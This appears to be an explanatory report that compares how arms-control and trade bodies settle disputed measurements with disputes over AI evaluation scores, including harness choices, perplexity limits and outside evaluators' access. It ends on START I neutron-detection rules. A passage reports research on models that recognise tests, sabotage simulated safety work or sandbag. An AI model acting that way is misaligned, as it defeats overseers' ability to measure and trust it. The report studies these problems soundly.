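# How treaty and trade bodies settle disputed measurements, and what they offer for disputed AI evaluation scores

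## Contested measurements and the bodies that settle them

The United States altered 41 B-52H bombers and 56 missile launch tubes on its submarines, and stopped counting them under New START, the treaty that then capped US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In February 2018 Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that it could not confirm what the United States had done to the tubes. The ministry called the exclusion unilateral and urged Washington to settle the matter, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

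A contested measurement is a reading, count or score that two parties to an agreement report or interpret differently. Such disagreements are common between states that have agreed on limits, because someone has to count, weigh or test whatever the limits cover, and the other side has to believe the result. The amounts at stake can be large. The 97 tubes and bombers were about an eighth of the 800 launchers and bombers that the treaty allowed each side, according to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Bilateral Measures* (2026).

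Several treaties and the World Trade Organization (WTO) have bodies that handle disputed measurements. Their experience now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because an agreement on AI might rest on evaluation scores. An evaluation score is the number an AI model receives on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions. Two parties can test the same model and report different scores.

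### Three kinds of dispute

Parties can disagree about what the instrument showed (a reading dispute), whether the test was done properly (a method dispute), or what the result means under the agreement (a rule dispute).

Two tiny tremors in western China on 22 June 2020 led to a dispute over how to interpret them. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), the United States accused China of testing a nuclear device that day. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation whose stations detected the tremors, said it could not determine the cause from its data alone.

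Any New START warhead count could have led to a dispute over method. Inspectors had the right to count the warheads on one missile, but the host could cover them first, and a cover with room for two warheads would have made the count worthless. The parties therefore agreed in advance that each warhead must have its own cover, as NTI's *New START Treaty* explains.

The disagreement over the submarine tubes was mainly a rule dispute. The two governments could agree on how many tubes the US Navy had altered and which parts it had removed, and still disagree on whether an altered tube counted as a launcher.

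The three kinds of dispute need different remedies. A second measurement can often end a reading dispute, and it can end a method dispute if the parties first agree on how to repeat the test. It doesn't help with a rule dispute, where both sides may already accept the number. A government that dislikes a result can also shift its objection from the reading to the method, and then to the rule, so a body with authority over only one kind of dispute may no longer be able to settle it.

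### Four ways to settle a dispute

The oldest way to settle a disputed measurement is for the parties to agree. New START had a standing commission of delegations from both parties, which acted only by agreement between them. According to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a US State Department fact sheet, the delegations could resolve compliance questions and make technical changes to the treaty's protocol, but could not alter either side's substantive rights or obligations. Two governments that agree can settle any kind of dispute, including one about what a rule means, but either can withhold its agreement indefinitely.

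An independent body can also settle a dispute by making a technical finding. A treaty organisation normally has a technical secretariat, the permanent international staff that collects data and carries out inspections. Staff at the International Data Centre in Vienna process signals from a worldwide network of sensors. According to a July factsheet from the CTBTO (2026), every state that has signed the test-ban treaty receives the location, magnitude, time and depth of a suspected nuclear explosion within hours of the event. Technical findings are best suited to disputes over readings, because technical staff can report what a sensor recorded or what a sample contained, but somebody else usually judges whether a state has broken its obligations.

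The decision often falls to a group of member states, which vote. Under the test-ban treaty, whose text is in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), an Executive Council (an elected group of members that takes decisions between full conferences) would consider any concern about non-compliance. It could ask a state to put things right within a set time, notify all the other members, or take the matter to the full conference. Unlike agreement between the parties, a vote produces a decision even when the accused state objects. But the voters are delegates with instructions from their governments, and they may well decide what the organisation will do about a measurement for reasons that have little to do with the measurement.

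The last of the four ways is a ruling by a tribunal. At the WTO, a panel of normally three people hears both governments and writes a reasoned report on whether one of them has broken the trade rules. Panellists serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. A panel can take up reading, method and rule disputes in one case, which in principle makes this the most complete of the four ways. But a tribunal needs parties that have accepted its authority beforehand, and nuclear powers have been unwilling to accept such authority over their arsenals.

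Most working systems combine these. Under the test-ban treaty, the technical secretariat prepares and supports an inspection and reports to the Executive Council, which makes the decisions. A WTO case starts with talks between the two governments, and the talks can continue after the panel has reported.

### Binding decisions and findings of fact

A decision is binding on a state when the state has a legal duty to carry it out. In international law, that duty generally comes from consent. A state that joins a treaty accepts its obligations, which may include a duty to follow the decisions of a body the treaty creates.

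States also make promises without taking on any legal duty. In 1991 and 1992 American, Soviet and Russian presidents announced cuts in their shorter-range nuclear weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that these were "political – and therefore not legally binding – commitments" and that Russia had disregarded its own. By contrast, NTI describes New START as having three tiers (the treaty, a protocol and technical annexes), all legally binding, so the detailed inspection procedures had the same legal standing as the main limits. Agreements reached in the commission could also have legal force. One published by the US Department of Defense, which the American and Russian commissioners signed in Geneva on 7 February 2012, took effect on signature and was to last as long as the treaty.

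A treaty's legal force does not ensure compliance, since no police force enforces it. The US State Department (2025) reported that since 2022 Russia had failed to meet its obligations to allow inspections and to convene the commission. Russia had announced in 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and accused the United States of serious violations of its own. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. The binding obligation gave the United States grounds to formally charge Russia with non-compliance and, in its view, to take countermeasures such as withholding its own data, but it did not get inspectors onto Russian bases.

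A finding of fact can carry weight without obliging anyone to act, because it narrows what each side can credibly claim. For example, the CTBTO's statement on the tremors of June 2020 did not bind China or the United States. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, gave the time and place of two events 12 seconds apart. He said the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these two were far below that level. A US official had put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

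After that statement, anyone who wants to prove a Chinese test needs evidence beyond the network's data, and nobody can cite the network as having cleared China. The organisation's staff had earlier reported seeing nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. The seismologist Ivan Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) had concluded from that report that either the event was too small for the network, or the analysts missed it, or there was no event. A finding that the data cannot decide the question is less satisfying than a verdict, but both governments have to account for it in their arguments.

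Findings also matter because delegates who vote on an alleged violation and panellists who write a ruling both need facts to start from. Facts from a staff that neither party controls are harder to dismiss than facts from a government with a stake in the outcome.

### The four systems and their present status

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, was signed in 2010 and took effect on 5 February 2011. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had a delegation from each country, each led by a commissioner, and was to meet at least twice a year in Geneva unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The treaty was to last ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five more, which they did in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026, as DiNanno confirmed to the Conference on Disarmament the next day. RFE/RL reported that Christopher Yeaw, a US Assistant Secretary of State, has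 since denied that any informal understanding keeps it in effect. The commission is therefore useful now as a precedent.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention and has 193 member states, according to Morocco World News' *Chemical Weapons Prevention* (2026). The full conference of members elects an Executive Council of 41 states, which supervises the technical secretariat and rotates its membership every two years, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. The Council's membership depends on geography, the importance of each country's chemical industry, and political and security interests.

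At its March 2026 session, the OPCW's Council considered a report on the destruction of abandoned chemical weapons and heard from the secretariat on verification (OPCW, 2026). In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). On 24 November 2026 Russia failed to win a Council seat for the 2027–2029 term, while Estonia and Poland won seats in the Eastern European group. Russia's representative objected that states with common military and political interests would hold more than a third of the seats, according to *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

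The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. Eight of them never have: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. A ninth, Russia, revoked its ratification in 2023, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) notes. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified.

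As a result, only half of the system operates. A preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year, and more than 90 per cent of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are running. The Executive Council exists only in the treaty text. It would have 51 members from six regions, and at least a third of each region's seats would go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities and other criteria, such as the number of monitoring stations they host. Until the treaty enters into force, nobody can request an on-site inspection under it, so the technical staff can report an ambiguous signal but cannot inspect the site.

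All WTO members meet as the Dispute Settlement Body, which sets up panels to hear disputes under the organisation's trade agreements and considers their reports. A standing Appellate Body used to hear appeals, but all seven of its seats are vacant, as Kanth reported in *WTO* (2026), and it can no longer hear them. The European Union says in the EEAS's *EU statements made at the regular Dispute Settlement Body meeting* (2026) that members have had no guarantee of a binding ruling at two levels since 11 December 2019. On 24 November 2026 a proposal from 132 members to start filling the seats failed for the 102nd time because the United States does not support it, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Panels still operate, and one reported in July 2026 on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles. Some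 members have joined an interim arrangement that lets them take appeals to arbitration.

Of the four, then, only the OPCW has its whole procedure legally available at the end of 2026.

### Points of comparison

What each system could offer for a disputed score depends on its composition, timing and force. Composition means who sits and whether they speak for a government or for themselves. Timing means how long each step may take and whether the parties can extend it. China and Türkiye, for instance, have asked WTO members to delay considering the July panel report until 17 December 2026 while they look for a settlement. Force means what legal duty, if any, an outcome creates, and for whom.

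The last is the record of which disputes were settled and which were left unresolved, and the evidence for it is uneven. The New START commission's work was confidential unless both sides agreed to release it, but its written agreements were open unless they agreed otherwise. Outsiders can therefore see what the two delegations agreed on far more easily than what they argued over and dropped, so the public record probably makes the commission look more successful than it was.

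## How AI evaluation scores come into dispute, and who settles them now

In November 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists the model at 100 per cent on its scoreboard, *Results*. On ARC Prize's standard test setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent, according to an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

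The two runs used different test setups, meaning the software, tools, prompts, time and computing budget with which testers run a model. Both numbers are correct readings, so any argument is about method, namely which run was the proper test of the model.

### How a team produces a score

To score a model, a team chooses a version of it and a set of tasks, builds a test setup, decides how many attempts the model gets, marks the answers and averages the marks. Two competent teams can do any of these steps differently.

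Even which model to test can be unclear, because one product name can cover several versions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside testers early snapshots of unreleased models, and let some cybersecurity and biology testers try versions with and without safety restrictions. A version that refuses dangerous requests will score far lower on a test of dangerous knowledge than one that answers them, though both contain the same knowledge. Testers can't always tell which version they have. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, could not verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. It was therefore unclear whether the institute's findings applied to the released product.

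Task sets contain mistakes. About 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, have errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93 per cent, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. A team that removes the faulty questions will report a higher score for a strong model than a team that keeps them. Designers also disagree about which tasks belong in a test. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, is a set of unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. It keeps problems that AI models could already solve, because its designers wanted the set to resemble physicists' actual work. Removing those problems would make the test harder and lower the scores.

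Test setups can differ greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups used to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the setup adapted to OpenAI's products, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record of long sessions. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

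| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

News coverage, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (a harness is the software part of a test setup), compared 62.7 per cent, from the best standard run, with 99.9 per cent, from the best adapted run. The two runs used different levels of effort. The adapted run scored higher even though it cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the standard run.

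The choice of setup can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3. On ARC Prize's scoreboard, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100 per cent to Claude's 97.72.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued in August 2026 about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent with the official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test through its own interface, kept the reasoning, and announced that its model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30.16 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets out both sides. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with the technology around it.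 ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. A narrower factual question was whether ARC Prize had used an outdated OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's already had.

ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results, each with a label. That works for a scoreboard, but an agreement that set a limit would have to specify which result counts. Companies now argue for the setup that gives the higher score, but a company close to a limit would argue for the one that gives the lower score.

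The number of attempts matters almost as much. Suppose a model gets five attempts at each task and has a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt. A team that averages the attempts reports about 30 per cent. A team that gives credit for any success reports 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵), and one that requires all five to succeed reports 0.2 per cent (0.3⁵). All three methods are legitimate. Giving credit for any success suits a test of whether a model can ever help someone build a weapon, since a determined user will try more than once. Requiring five successes suits a test of reliability.

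In *TheoPhysEval*, a computer compares the model's final answer with an answer key, whereas in First Proof, a comparable mathematics challenge, people judge the proofs. GPT-6 Astra eventually scored 49 out of 50 on the physics problems, but graders had first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the physicists' own solutions contained errors. Each such correction raises the score by two percentage points. If a team rechecks only the answers marked wrong, its corrections can raise the score but never lower it. Answer keys will probably cause more disputes as models surpass the experts who write them.

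Even averaging, seemingly the most mechanical step, requires a choice of weights. If a model solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 2 of 10 hard ones, its average is 84 per cent over all tasks but 55 per cent over the two categories. Indexes that merge many tests raise the same problem on a larger scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that turns results on many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic built its own version, mostly from internal benchmarks. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, according to a page of third-party notes on the index titled *Epoch AI*.

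### Chance, and models that recognise a test

Two scores can differ by chance even when the method is identical. The 50 physics problems are a sample of the many that Chandra and colleagues could have set, and another 50 would have given a somewhat different result. For 49 correct answers out of 50, the usual formula for a margin of error gives a range of 94 to 102 per cent, although a score cannot exceed 100. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives roughly 90 to 99.6 per cent. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and on small tests it makes scores look much more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warned about this in a 2025 position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*.

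Large indexes have margins of error too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a rival model scoring two points higher or lower may be no better or worse.

When two teams test a model on the same tasks, their scores share any error that comes from the choice of tasks, so that error can't explain a gap between them. The gap must come from random variation in the model's answers between runs or from differences in method. Repeating the test many times averages out the random variation but not the differences in method. A large gap that remains after many runs therefore points to method, which is useful to know before anyone alleges bad faith.

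A further difficulty, with no counterpart in weapons inspection, is that some models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently when they do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company, and separately examined how well the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which awareness of evaluation affected models' behaviour. When a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms, developers call this sandbagging.

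A chemical sample has the same composition in every laboratory, so a second laboratory can check the first one's result. An AI model, however, may behave differently when a test looks artificial. If one team's test looks artificial and another's looks like real work, both teams can follow their procedures correctly and still disagree. Repeating the artificial test won't reveal the problem, because the model may respond to it the same way every time.

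### What government institutes found when they tested together

The best evidence on how much careful testers' results differ comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that test AI models and wanted their results to agree. The network has run three joint exercises. In the pilot, members tested one model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. They wrote down their methods and debugged the code together before comparing results. Their first finding was that small differences in method can have a large effect.

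The second exercise looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, alongside Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States and China, home to the strongest models, are not on that list. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

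In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on agents, which are AI programs that plan, use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Another part measured how often agents behaved safely in various languages. UK AISI reports that the highest pass rates in any language were about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier exercise on conversation.

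The apparent collapse in safety is uncertain because the two exercises used different models, amounts of data and topics, and the institutes themselves called the comparison only directional. Agents may well be harder to make safe, however. The averages also hid differences. Safeguards in English were marginally stronger overall, with a pass rate of about 40 per cent, but for some models and risks English lagged behind other languages. Someone could therefore use the same results to argue that English is the safest language or that it isn't.

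None of these institutes had anything to lose from a high or low score, and they shared their code. Governments with a treaty limit at stake would have reasons to hide their methods and defend their numbers, so a real dispute would probably be harder to settle than the joint exercises suggest.

### The argument over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity requires no tasks, graders or tools. It measures how well a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, which the model learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of its training. Testers give the model text it has not seen before and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities,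 and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments.

OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers adopt common limits and not cross the first until their ability to monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone.

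Perplexity is attractive for settling disputes because it requires no answer key and no decision about how many attempts to allow. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called it a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and raised several objections to limiting models by loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks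 may be more dangerous. He also argued that developers could game the measure, and that losses are not comparable between companies because each company measures loss on its own code.

Differences in tokenizers are a reason to doubt even comparisons within one company. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into fragments for a model, and loss is an average per fragment. If two models predict a text equally well overall, but one cuts it into 1,000 fragments and the other into 900, the second has a loss about 11 per cent higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text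 is small. He still considers the measure useful, since the change from one model to the next within a family matters most at first.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers evidence on how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. It examines models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75. On that estimate, a cap would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a cap left them no other way to improve.

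Kaplan's main objection seems right, because two models with equal loss and such different abilities can't be equally safe in any useful sense. But his evidence rests on Anthropic's internal index, which outsiders can reproduce no more easily than OpenAI's loss on private code. Testing all models on the same secret text, and calculating loss per character instead of per fragment, would remove much of the difficulty of comparing them. Somebody would have to keep the text secret and run every company's model on it, and the companies have not named anyone to do so.

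### Who can settle a disagreement today

No international body can rule on a disputed evaluation score. No treaty in force makes such a score the test of compliance, and no international organisation can make a developer hand over a model for a retest. The network of institutes can run tests together and publish the results, but it has no power over developers or its own members. The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess existing research, not to decide cases. Two governments could appoint an arbitrator for a single dispute if both were willing.

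Anyone can retest a model whose weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, all done without the company's involvement. METR assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies, because only they could provide early access and internal information. A disagreement over a closed model's score therefore normally stays between the company and the evaluators it has given access.

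Those evaluators have gained some independence in the past year. Contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 required outside testers to get written approval before publishing their findings. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

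OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. Transluce's stay is shorter, six weeks from early December, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
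- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce takes no payment for the pilot.

A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to a contact person at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee receives the full, unredacted report. This defined procedure is more than most outside testers have had, but every step leads to someone on OpenAI's side. OpenAI therefore decides disputes over tests of its own model, whereas neither party to New START could impose its view on the other.

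The pilot also falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted that pledge with the much more restrictive programme that followed, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the company appeared to be retreating from the pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors earlier in the autumn, which included time for the company to fix problems before findings come out. That delay is reasonable when the finding is a dangerous flaw, but when it is a score above an agreed limit, the delay would let a company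 change the model before anyone outside knew.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published on 20 October 2026, is the clearest recent case of an outside body checking a company's own judgement. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it disagreed about why, attributing this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

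Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review does not oblige Anthropic to act, and it depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also depended on cooperation from the participating companies, which approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

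The US government has so far relied on voluntary pledges. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The European Union has gone further than anyone else in giving a public authority power over evaluations. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office test a general-purpose model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. Before requesting access, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about the developer's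 own tests.

Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of experts, independent of AI developers, to advise the AI Office and help it develop evaluation methods. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The Commission decides whether to act on the alert. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

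So a company and the AI Office have a way to settle a dispute over a model's score, and the outcome binds the company. Two governments that disagree about a score have no equivalent. The Act covers models on the European market and the duties of the companies that supply them, and it gives the Commission no authority over a disagreement between, say, the United States and China about what one of their models can do.

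## How parties agree on a measurement rule beforehand

Arms control negotiators have long tried to prevent measurement disputes by agreeing in writing beforehand which readings will count as a pass. If the agreement specifies the instrument, the number of readings and the calculation, inspectors from rival governments who follow it should reach the same verdict.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed such a rule because inspectors could not see which of two Soviet missiles a sealed canister held. The treaty banned the SS-20, which had three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which had one. According to a history of the inspections, *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured the neutrons from both types in the summer of 1989, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the figures. Later inspectors compared each canister with these benchmarks.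 If the reading differed by no more than 50 per cent, both sides accepted that the missile was permitted. If it differed by more, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened whatever the readings, which let them check the rule itself.

### START I's comparison number

START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a more exact rule. Its purpose, as McNeilly and Rothstein explain in a report on the detection equipment, was to check that air-launched cruise missiles declared non-nuclear did not carry nuclear warheads. The procedure is in Agreement 24 of November 1994, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment at Weapons Storage Areas*. (That commission was START I's forerunner of the New START one.) An escort from the host country operates the detector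 while the inspectors watch:

1. The escort takes two counts of background neutrons at least ten metres from the object and averages them. If the average is above 450, the escort has to find another place.
2. The two sides take the square root of the average, multiply it by four, add the result to the average and round up. This gives the comparison number.
3. The inspectors choose up to four points along the missile or its container. The escort takes two counts at each point, with the detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from the surface, and averages them, again rounding up.
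4. If no average exceeds the comparison number, the inspectors have finished with that object. If any does, they record it and inspect the object further.

For example, a background of 100 counts has a square root of 10, so the comparison number is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. An object passes if it averages 140 counts or fewer.

### How often the rule is wrong

Neutrons arrive at random, so repeated counts vary even when nothing has changed. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. If the true background is B, a single count has variance B, and the average of two counts has variance B/2. The average of two counts taken with an object that emits no neutrons has the same variance. Because the two averages are independent, their variances add, so the difference between them has variance B/2 + B/2 = B and standard deviation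 √B.

The margin of 4√B is therefore four standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by that much about 3 times in 100,000, which is roughly the chance of a false alarm at each point.

That figure is slightly too favourable because it treats the margin as fixed. In practice, the margin is calculated from the measured background, so it shrinks when that measurement happens to be low. At a true background of 100, a fuller Poisson calculation gives a false alarm rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per point, or at most about 4 in 10,000 for four points, so an honest host still faces little risk of a false alarm.

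A wide margin also lets weak sources through. An object that adds 40 counts to a background of 100 would pass about half the time. The negotiators could accept this because a plutonium warhead is a strong source. Glaser (2022), in *Passive Radiation Detection Techniques for Absence Measurements*, estimates that a plausible one emits around 100,000 neutrons per second. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues (2023), in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, describe a field test in Switzerland with a slightly weaker source. Their detector recorded 4,485 counts in 150 seconds, against a comparison number of 28. The gap between a warhead and an empty container is so large that the exact threshold hardly matters.

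Shielding could narrow the gap. By Glaser's figures, 15 to 20 centimetres of borated polyethylene, a plastic that absorbs neutrons, stops about 90 per cent of the neutrons from a plutonium source. Agreement 24 therefore has a separate test for containers. The escort puts a small neutron source inside the closed container and takes two counts from outside, then repeats the counts at the same distance without the wall. After subtracting the background, the two sides divide the result through the wall by the result without it. If the ratio is below 0.5 at any point, they record it. A wall that stopped 90 per cent of the neutrons would give a ratio of about 0.1.

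### When to measure again

These calculations are useful only if the detector works, so Agreement 24 also lets both sides check it before they use it. The inspectors take two background counts. If the counts differ by no more than 30 per cent of their average, the inspectors use that average as the background value. Otherwise, they take a third count and compare it with the closer of the first two. If those two counts agree to within 30 per cent, their average becomes the background value. If they don't, the inspectors record all three counts and the equipment fails the check.

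Suppose the first two counts are 80 and 120. They differ by 40 per cent of their average, so the inspectors count again. If the third count is 110, it is close enough to 120, and the background value becomes the average of the two, 115. If the third count is 165, it differs from 120 by about 32 per cent of their average, and the equipment fails.

Working detectors sometimes fail the first comparison by chance. At a true background of 100, the difference between two single counts has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. The limit of 30 is about 2.1 standard deviations, so two honest readings differ by more than this about 3 per cent of the time. At 400 counts, the standard deviation is about 28 and the limit is 120, which honest readings exceed about 2 times in 100,000. At 25 counts, they exceed the limit nearly 30 per cent of the time. A fixed percentage limit is therefore stricter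 at low counts than at high ones. A margin based on the square root of the count keeps the failure rate roughly constant.

The third count makes up for most of this. At 100 counts, fewer than 1 working detector in 10,000 would fail both comparisons. The rule also forbids a fourth count, so neither side can keep measuring until it gets the answer it wants.

Two counts can agree even if the detector consistently fails to register radiation. The inspectors therefore also hold a calibration source of known strength against the detector and take two more counts, which must agree to within 30 per cent. They use these counts to calculate the detector's sensitivity, which must be within 15 per cent of the laboratory value marked on it. If no detector passes at the inspection site, the inspectors record this and continue without one.

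### Inspecting the other side's instruments

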